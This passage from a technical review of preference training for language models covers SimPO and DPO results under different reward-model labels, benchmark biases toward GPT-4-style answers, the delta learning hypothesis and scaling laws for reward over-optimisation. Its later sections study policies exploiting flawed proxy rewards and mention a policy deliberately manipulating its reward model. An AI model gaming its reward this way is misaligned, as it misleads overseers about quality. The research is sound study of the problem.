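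If the reward model swaps the labels on such a pair, the label marks the worse response as preferred while the policy favours the better one by 0.6. The weight is then 0.95 under the old settings and almost exactly 1 under the new ones. A wrong label therefore gets about twice the weight of a right one under the old settings, and about 21 times the weight under the new ones. So the new settings suit clean labels, and they might have hurt a policy trained on PairRM's. The missing run, with PairRM labels and β = 10, could have scored above or below 44.7%.

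A rerun by another group avoids most of this problem. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which proposes a variant of SimPO, trained seven of the nine methods in both Llama-3 settings and searched the same range of hyperparameters for each. For SimPO, the range stopped at β = 8 and γ = 1.6, so it excluded the new hyperparameter values. The paper names ArmoRM as the labeller in its second setting but names no labeller in the first. SimPO's version numbering and the closely matching scores suggest it was PairRM. Each cell gives the score in the first setting and then in the second, in per cent.

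| Method | AlpacaEval 2 LC | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2 → 51.9 | 31.2 → 33.9 | 31.9 → 26.1 |
| IPO | 35.9 → 40.6 | 30.2 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 31.1 |
| CPO | 29.6 → 36.5 | 29.4 → 34.2 | 26.3 → 29.4 |
| KTO | 38.3 → 41.4 | 30.3 → 28.9 | 30.3 → 27.1 |
| ORPO | 31.6 → 36.5 | 26.3 → 30.4 | 26.6 → 28.8 |
| R-DPO | 40.3 → 51.6 | 32.9 → 35.0 | 33.1 → 29.2 |
| SimPO | 43.8 → 55.6 | 32.6 → 33.6 | 33.5 → 28.5 |

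SimPO gained 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 without the new β and γ, more than in the original experiment. This is the best reason to think that the labels caused the improvement. The seven methods gained 7.8 points on average, compared with 7.3 for the same seven in the original table.

The gains for individual methods are much less stable. IPO gained 11.2 points in the original experiment and 4.7 in the rerun, while R-DPO's gain rose from 6.9 to 11.3. These differences are several times the reported standard deviation, so tuning and chance in training must account for them. It is reasonable to claim that the swap adds about seven or eight points on AlpacaEval 2 for this policy, but not that it helps IPO more than DPO.

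*β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β during training based on the gap between the reward model's scores. Applied to SimPO, setting β for each batch gave 45.65% with PairRM and 54.86% with ArmoRM, while setting it for each pair gave 43.84% and 49.05%. Because the size of the reward model's scores affects training as well as its rankings, these runs test more than the labels. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SimPO's original dataset and reported 41.84% for DPO and 44.01% for SimPO, close to the 2024 figures. It used ArmoRM labels to train a different policy, so it reproduces only the PairRM side of the comparison.

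### The learning rate and what the policy forgot

Users complained that the released Llama-3 SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. To investigate, Meng and colleagues trained models on the ArmoRM data at three learning rates. With no worked examples in the prompt, they tested these models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

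| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 LC (%) | Grade-school maths (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (the released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ lowered the ArmoRM policy's score to 44.6%, almost exactly what PairRM's labels had given at the original rate. Both SimPO runs in the original comparison used 10⁻⁶, so the learning rate does not account for the gain from switching reward models. But a team that used ArmoRM's labels with the lower rate and compared its score with the published PairRM result would have wrongly concluded that the reward model made no difference.

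The first 18.6 points of chat improvement came with a 1.5-point drop in maths and a slight rise in MMLU. The next 9.1 points came with drops of 19.6 points in maths and 7.4 in MMLU. Most developers would prefer the middle row, but these experiments don't show how far apart PairRM and ArmoRM would be at that row's learning rate. The nine-point gap between them was measured at the learning rate where maths scores fell sharply.

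ArmoRM did not cause the forgetting. Separate tests, with five worked examples in the maths prompts, cover the policies from both rounds. The starting model scored 68.7% on maths, SimPO with PairRM labels 50.7%, and SimPO with ArmoRM labels 55.7%. Seven of the nine methods did better on maths with ArmoRM's labels than with PairRM's, KTO by more than nine points. So at least for SimPO, where the learning rate is known to have stayed fixed, the stronger reward model improved chat and reduced the loss in maths.

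The drop in MMLU score depends on how the model is prompted. With five examples in the prompt, the released model scored 66.5%, compared with 67.1% before training. The policy had evidently kept most of its knowledge but had become worse at producing it without examples.

Meng and colleagues also tried adding an imitation term to the SimPO loss, which pushes the policy to make the preferred response likely regardless of how likely the rejected one is. The maths score recovered from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, a larger drop than going back to PairRM would have caused.

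### Gemma-2-9B with ArmoRM labels

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues applied the ArmoRM recipe to a stronger policy, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Training used 50,000 examples and 16 hours of H100 time, according to their conference slides.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 LC (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Grade-school maths (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before training | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
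| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO (the released model) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

Here chat performance improved with no loss in maths, though MMLU fell by half a point. Changing the learning rate between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ also had little effect, with the length-controlled win rate staying between 71.0% and 72.4%, whereas Llama-3 gained nine points when its learning rate doubled. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two starting models that they don't explain.

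The Gemma-2 result doesn't show how much a better reward model helps, because nobody trained Gemma-2 on PairRM's labels for comparison. It does show that ArmoRM's labels can support a large improvement without forgetting. Unlike the Llama-3 comparison, it also includes a test with human readers. On Chatbot Arena, the released model ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma-2-9B-it, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

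### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

PairRM and ArmoRM were both trained on UltraFeedback ratings written by GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo judges both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. If GPT-4 prefers a certain tone or layout, a reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the policy. This would raise the policy's score with a judge from the same family without necessarily making its answers better for human readers.

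PairRM and ArmoRM share this link to GPT-4, so the link alone cannot produce a gap between them. It would widen the gap if ArmoRM matched GPT-4's preferences more closely. That seems likely enough, because ArmoRM has twenty times as many parameters and was trained to predict GPT-4's UltraFeedback ratings on five separate scales. A closer match would make ArmoRM better at judging quality and at reproducing GPT-4's quirks, and a win rate decided by GPT-4 Turbo combines both effects.

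The most worrying evidence is in the last column of the rerun table, the style-controlled win rate, which adjusts for formatting, such as headings and lists, as well as for length. *AlphaDPO* found that this rate fell by between 3.2 and 5.8 points for DPO, KTO, R-DPO and SimPO when ArmoRM's labels replaced PairRM's, although the ordinary Arena-Hard score rose for three of the four. The policies may have learnt a style of presentation that the judge scores highly, while their answers became somewhat worse in other respects. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for formatting, so its larger gains could contain the same effect. However, the style-controlled score rose for IPO, CPO and ORPO, and controlling for style can also remove credit for formatting that helps the reader. All of the policies stayed above the starting model's 22.1%.

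Meng and colleagues also ran their policies on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, which use answer keys instead of a model as judge. ArmoRM's labels led to a higher average score than PairRM's for all nine methods, by about one point on average and by 2.5 points for SimPO. SimPO's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 60.7% to 63.9%. Shared preferences between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo cannot explain these gains. However, the gains are small, and the tests measure something rather different from the quality of a chat answer.

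An independent second judge would help. *RainbowPO* (2024), which trained the same Llama-3 policy on ArmoRM's labels, added Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge to reduce possible bias from GPT-4, and cites 67.5% agreement between that judge and humans. But the policy and ArmoRM's backbone, Llama-3 8B, are both Llama-3 models. A Llama judge therefore replaces one model-family connection with another, and would probably favour ArmoRM over PairRM, which isn't built on Llama.

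The same difficulty affects attempts to check the labels themselves. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a pair in SimPO's ArmoRM-labelled data where the reward model scored the wrong answer well above the right one, although the policy's own probabilities favoured the right one. They then selected one set of training pairs by giving priority to those on which the reward model and the policy strongly disagreed, and a second set that left most of those pairs out. When GPT-4 judged the selected pairs again, it agreed with ArmoRM notably more often on the second set. They infer that the second set contained fewer wrong labels. That may be so, and ArmoRM clearly still makes mistakes that a better reward model could avoid. But ArmoRM's labels come partly from GPT-4's ratings, so agreement with GPT-4 is a doubtful measure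 of whether they are correct.

It is unclear how far AlpacaEval 2 can be trusted for policies like these. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) still reports the length-controlled win rate because it correlates with human votes, and uses the same GPT-4 Turbo judge from late 2023. But the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena is for a broad collection of models, so it does not show that the benchmark correctly ranks a model trained on labels from a reward model that learnt from GPT-4.

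Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO's results suggest that AlpacaEval 2 win rates can overstate how much people prefer a model. The model scored 72.4%, 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (55.0%), but human voters placed it about level with Gemma-2-27B-it, according to Meng and colleagues' slides. Human votes confirmed that the Gemma policy had improved, but did not confirm a gain of anything like 21 points. The smaller Llama-3 policy similarly scored 44.7% even with PairRM's labels, above Claude 3 Opus (40.5%), then Anthropic's largest model, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4%). The SimPO paper reports no human votes for the Llama-3 policies, the only ones trained on both sets of labels.

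## Preference labels from other reward models and from none

The SimPO experiments compared only two reward models and mostly used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine and used human judges. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict how useful a reward model will be in training. To check the benchmark's predictions, they trained a policy with each reward model.

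### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena. Every reward model scored the same 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. DPO then produced one policy per reward model. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on which policy's answer was better.

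The last column shows how often each reward model agreed with a separate set of 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 well-known chat models.

| Source of the labels | Arena score | 95% interval | Agreement with human votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1 |
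| ArmoRM (8B) | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6 |
| None (the untrained policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. For comparison, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 1228, 50 points above the untrained 8B model.

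The choice of reward model mattered to human readers. Labels from the top four clearly improved the policy, but those from the bottom four made no detectable difference. ArmoRM came fifth, and its policy would beat the untrained one in about 52% of votes. That gain is uncertain because the two intervals overlap, and they don't account for variation between training runs.

This is far from the 22 points that DPO with ArmoRM's labels added to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the difference must come from the training, because Frick and colleagues trained a newer policy on far fewer prompts than UltraFeedback has, and their rejected responses were often not the worst of the group. But the result adds to the suspicion that AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates the improvement people notice. PairRM was not among the nine, so the votes don't show how far behind ArmoRM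 it would have finished.

Larger reward models did not reliably lead to better policies. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a policy that scored 31 points higher than the one from its 20-billion-parameter model, and the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest-scoring policy.

### Which tests predicted the votes

Among these nine reward models, all of which did well on RewardBench, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score for the trained policy.

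The best predictor of the Arena results that Frick and colleagues found was a reward model's plain agreement with individual human votes. They report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit any kind of prompt on which its reward model is weak.

The reward models were also measured by whether their average scores over thousands of answers put the 20 chat models in the right order. This measure had almost no predictive value. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model ordered them almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, yet it agreed with individual votes less often than any other reward model tested. Errors on single pairs can cancel out in an average over many pairs, but DPO trains on the single pairs, so the errors remain in its training data.

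Nine policies are a small sample for testing dozens of candidate measures, and the headline correlation depends heavily on two of them. The table's figures give a correlation between agreement and Arena score of about 0.7 for all nine reward models, but only about 0.3 without the two Athene models. Several of the researchers also helped to build Athene, although the voters had no way of favouring it. A trivial rule that prefers the longer answer agreed with people 59.8% of the time. OffsetBias agreed with them slightly less often than that, but still produced the fourth-best policy.

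Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on a task closer to DPO labelling, which was to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to a question with a checkable answer. ArmoRM chose the correct answer 61% of the time and Athene-RM-70B 69%. If those rates held in training, 39% of ArmoRM's labels would be wrong, and by the earlier formula 22% of the signal would remain at the first step, against 38% for Athene. Chat prompts may be easier or harder than these questions, but 61% is probably a more realistic figure for ArmoRM than its 90% on RewardBench. Averaged over subjects, accuracy on this test also predicted the Arena results fairly well. It predicted them just as well after a correction for style, whereas agreement with votes did not.

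### A reward model against a prompted chat model

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found another case where labels from the model with the higher RewardBench score led to the worse policy. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained on preferences. Two labellers scored four responses to each instruction. One was version 0.2 of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, then top of the RewardBench leaderboard with 94.3%. The other was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that ranked 40th with 84.0%, which they gave a short prompt to rate each response from 0 to 9. The policy trained with DPO on the chat model's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average than the one trained on the Skywork model's labels, and it did better on every benchmark.

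He and colleagues conclude that RewardBench may undervalue prompted chat models, and that a model that writes its rating as text captures overall quality better than one with a purpose-built scoring layer. The first conclusion looks right, but the second does not follow, because the labellers also differ in size, base model and training data.

In the paper's own tests, the labelling prompt mattered about as much as the switch from Skywork to Llama. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated one response at a time, the trained policy averaged 43.45. When it rated two together, the average fell to between 40.33 and 41.75, depending on the prompt's wording. The labeller wrote its ratings as text in every case. If the 1.4-point gap between Llama and Skywork refers to the same average, the Skywork policy scored about 42.05, which is better than all five policies trained with paired ratings. Rating one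 response at a time also beat the simplest paired prompt, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the labelling and when the instructions came from UltraFeedback.

A simpler explanation is that Skywork's model was the weaker judge. In Frick and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of it agreed with 56.6% of human votes, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agreed with 64% or 65%, depending on the prompt. Athene-RM-70B, which has a purpose-built scoring layer, agreed with 66.6%, so having such a layer doesn't by itself make a model a worse judge. Version 0.2 of Skywork's model may have been better than the earlier one, but it would have needed to improve a lot to match Llama.

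Preferences shared with the judges could also have helped the chat model, since GPT-4 models judge four of the six benchmarks. They cannot fully explain its advantage, because its labels also gave better results on the other two benchmarks, which use fixed answers or programs to check responses.

Other choices in He and colleagues' experiments affected the results much more than the choice of labeller did. Pairs whose ratings differed by two or three points gave results 5.4 points higher on average than pairs whose ratings differed by four or more. Pairs with a highly rated preferred response gave results 9.35 points higher than pairs with a poorly rated one. The choice of responses in a pair can evidently matter more than the choice of labeller, and the delta learning hypothesis is an extreme version of this idea.

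### Pairs labelled by model size

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built preference pairs without a judge. For each prompt, they labeled a small model's response as preferred and a response from a smaller model in the same family as rejected, regardless of what the responses said. They hypothesize that a policy can learn from the difference (the delta) between two responses even when it could write a better response than either.

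Geng and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so they could compare their data with the data its developers had used. For that dataset, much stronger models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, wrote the responses, and GPT-4o rated them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced everything else. The scores below are percentages. MATH contains competition problems, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

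| Preference pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 57.7 |
| The same Qwen responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 | 40.6 | 79.5 | 62.4 |
| The original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 56.1 |

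The best preference data made without a judge worked as well as the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, about the same as the policy before training, and the 1.5B model averages 45.8, so the trained policy scored well above both models that generated its training data.

The row with GPT-4o's labels bears most directly on reward model strength, because only the labels changed. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's did not raise the average. If GPT-4o was right wherever the two differed, the size rule had an error rate of 19.5%. By the earlier formulas, that error rate leaves 61% of the signal at the first step, and making up for the loss takes about 2.7 times as many pairs. Geng and colleagues had about 265,000 pairs, which was probably plenty. The labels still affected what the policy learned, since switching to GPT-4o's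 raised TruthfulQA by almost five points and lowered MATH by two.

Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests, so without a judge, the size rule often labels the worse response to these prompts as preferred. The policy's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. It also fell, to 79.1%, with the original Tülu 3 data, so the prompts may account for much of the drop, but Geng and colleagues suspect that the 3B model's weaker safety accounts for some of it.

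### Why a difference can be enough

DPO compares two responses, so whatever they have in common largely cancels out. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial goal, changing the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged.

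They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that a single list of weights defines. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the ideal ones, so that α = 1 is perfect. The student has α₀, the stronger teacher α_c and the weaker teacher α_r. On average, training moves the student along the stronger teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's, each scaled to length one. The part of this movement that points towards the ideal weights is α_c − α_r, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The student improves if

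(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in the update).

For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.10. The right side is usually close to zero when there are many weights, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs at these accuracies would improve the student. Training for too long still harms the student, because it eventually learns the teachers' errors.

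Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with one model in each pair supplying the preferred responses and the other the rejected ones. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses also stopped helping once they were about as good as the policy's own. Two pairings made the policy worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the policy to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

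### When the difference is a shortcut

The proof needs the teachers' errors to be unrelated to the student's, and real language models have consistent habits. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how these habits can mislead a policy. If the larger model uses some feature of style in a share p of its responses and the smaller model in a share q, that feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

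1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If 70% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's contain headings, a policy could order 70% of the pairs correctly based on headings alone. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut.

Delta learning did poorly in these experiments. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on preference data with responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Delta learning data, which came from single pairs of models and was labelled by model size, lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. Other policies, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar gap. On maths problems, formatting alone perfectly separated one pair's preferred responses from its rejected ones.

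This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, including one in which their data matched judge-labelled data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Length may partly explain the difference. In Curci and colleagues' main pair, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time, whereas in Geng and colleagues' best data the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average. But pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length bias and still did poorly. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best for Geng and colleagues, so the disagreement may be due to which models wrote the responses.

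He and colleagues had found signs of the same problem. Their trained policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when either its own responses or those of other models could be preferred. The average fell to 23.4 when all the preferred responses came from the policy and all the rejected ones from other models. The reverse arrangement lowered it to 15.9, slightly below the untrained policy. A judge therefore not only corrects individual labels but also makes authorship a less reliable clue to which response is preferred, because it sometimes prefers the weaker model's response. Mixing more models also helps. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still with no judge, three of four policies improved on the single-pair average, though they stayed well below the policies trained on judged data.

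Results on reasoning are more favourable to the hypothesis but harder to interpret. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter policy learned about as well from pairs that preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to a 3-billion-parameter model's as it did from DeepSeek-R1's responses with checked answers. In a separate test, correct labels made little difference. Pairs that preferred a right answer to a wrong one raised the maths score from 71.1% to 73.0%, and even pairs that preferred the wrong answer raised it somewhat. When a policy improves with almost any labels, similar results from weak and strong data are little evidence that the strong data was unnecessary.

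*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a family of open models on both judge-labelled pairs and pairs with a deliberately weak rejected response. Curci and colleagues cite its finding that the two kinds of pairs complement each other.

These results do not show that a weak reward model is good enough for online training. The size rule works because the two responses come from models of clearly different ability, which makes most pairs easy to label. In the SimPO recipe, one checkpoint writes all five responses, so there is no larger model to prefer and the responses need a judge. The nearest judge-free substitute is to prefer the policy's own response to a weaker model's. Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 64.3%.

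## Over-optimisation measured with a gold reward model

The experiments so far mostly evaluated each policy only at the end of training, so they don't show how the result would have changed with more training. This matters because a policy trained against a flawed reward model can improve for a while and then get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that it follows simple curves and that a larger reward model delays the fall.

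### A gold judge and its copies

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a huge number of votes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the better one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

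One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from ten responses, but picked a response about a tornado when given 100. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts changes smoothly.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set R to zero at the start. The fitted curves are

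best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a drives the improvement and b drives the later decline. Each method has its own values of a and b.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b · exp(a/b − 1). If optimisation continues past the peak, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance (four times the KL divergence) for best-of-N, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the KL divergence) for reinforcement learning.

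Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning curve because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.8 for five responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Picking the best of five, as in the SimPO recipe, is therefore very mild optimisation by itself, but training on the resulting pairs can move the policy much further from its starting point.

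Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. A response with proxy reward s then has an expected gold reward of

s · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real. Such noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learnt that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

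### A weak and a strong proxy

In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of a fitted proxies of every size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. The table below applies the reinforcement learning curve to two invented proxies, both with a = 1. The weak proxy has b = 0.5 and the strong one has b = 0.4.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, weak proxy | Gold reward, strong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
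| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Lowering b by a fifth raises the peak gold reward by about a third, and the peak occurs at nearly three times the KL divergence. The weak and strong proxies give the same gold reward at a KL divergence of 1, and at 4 the strong proxy gives only about a tenth more. At 55, the policy trained with the weak proxy has lost all its gain, while the policy trained with the strong proxy has kept most of it.

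The measured benefit of a stronger reward model therefore depends on how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Two reward models that would give very different results in a long run may show almost no difference in a short one.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Both best-of-N coefficients also changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times left the gold reward unchanged, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

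Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of model size or amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, a good held-out test would be enough to measure reward model strength.

Gao and colleagues also tested a 6-billion-parameter policy. It started out better than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. These results suggest that a larger policy does not need a stronger reward model to avoid over-optimisation. However, they tested only two sizes, and they warn that this could change if a policy were capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

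At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

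### Newer laws for data and distance

The missing rule for data arrived in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gold gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They derived this from a simplified model in which the policy picks among responses with normally distributed gold rewards. Then they tested how the peak depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

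For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the proposed √(log M) law, but √(log M) fit significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%. Multiplying the data by 100 also adds only log 100, or about 4.6, to the amount of useful optimisation, measured in KL divergence. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to strengthen a reward model. However, Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt in every dataset, so their smallest dataset covered just two prompts, and part of the early gain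 must come from seeing more kinds of prompt. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out what an ideal optimiser would achieve. As the description of DPO explained, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The resulting gain in gold reward is exactly the covariance, over the starting policy's responses, between

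gold reward and exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β),

where r is the proxy reward and β is the price of moving. A lower β concentrates the weight on the responses with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy's accuracy among those matters more and more.

In a simple example, three responses start out equally likely and have gold rewards of −1, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1.3. The proxy orders two of the three pairs correctly but swaps the top two responses, and that one mistake is enough to cause over-optimisation. As β decreases, the average gold reward rises from 0 to 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.29 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.05 at β = 0.1, where the policy nearly always produces the third response.

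Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the gold reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit for a given KL divergence, while PPO and DPO fell well short. The PPO result supports the earlier finding that PPO uses KL divergence inefficiently.

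### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate stood in for the gold reward.

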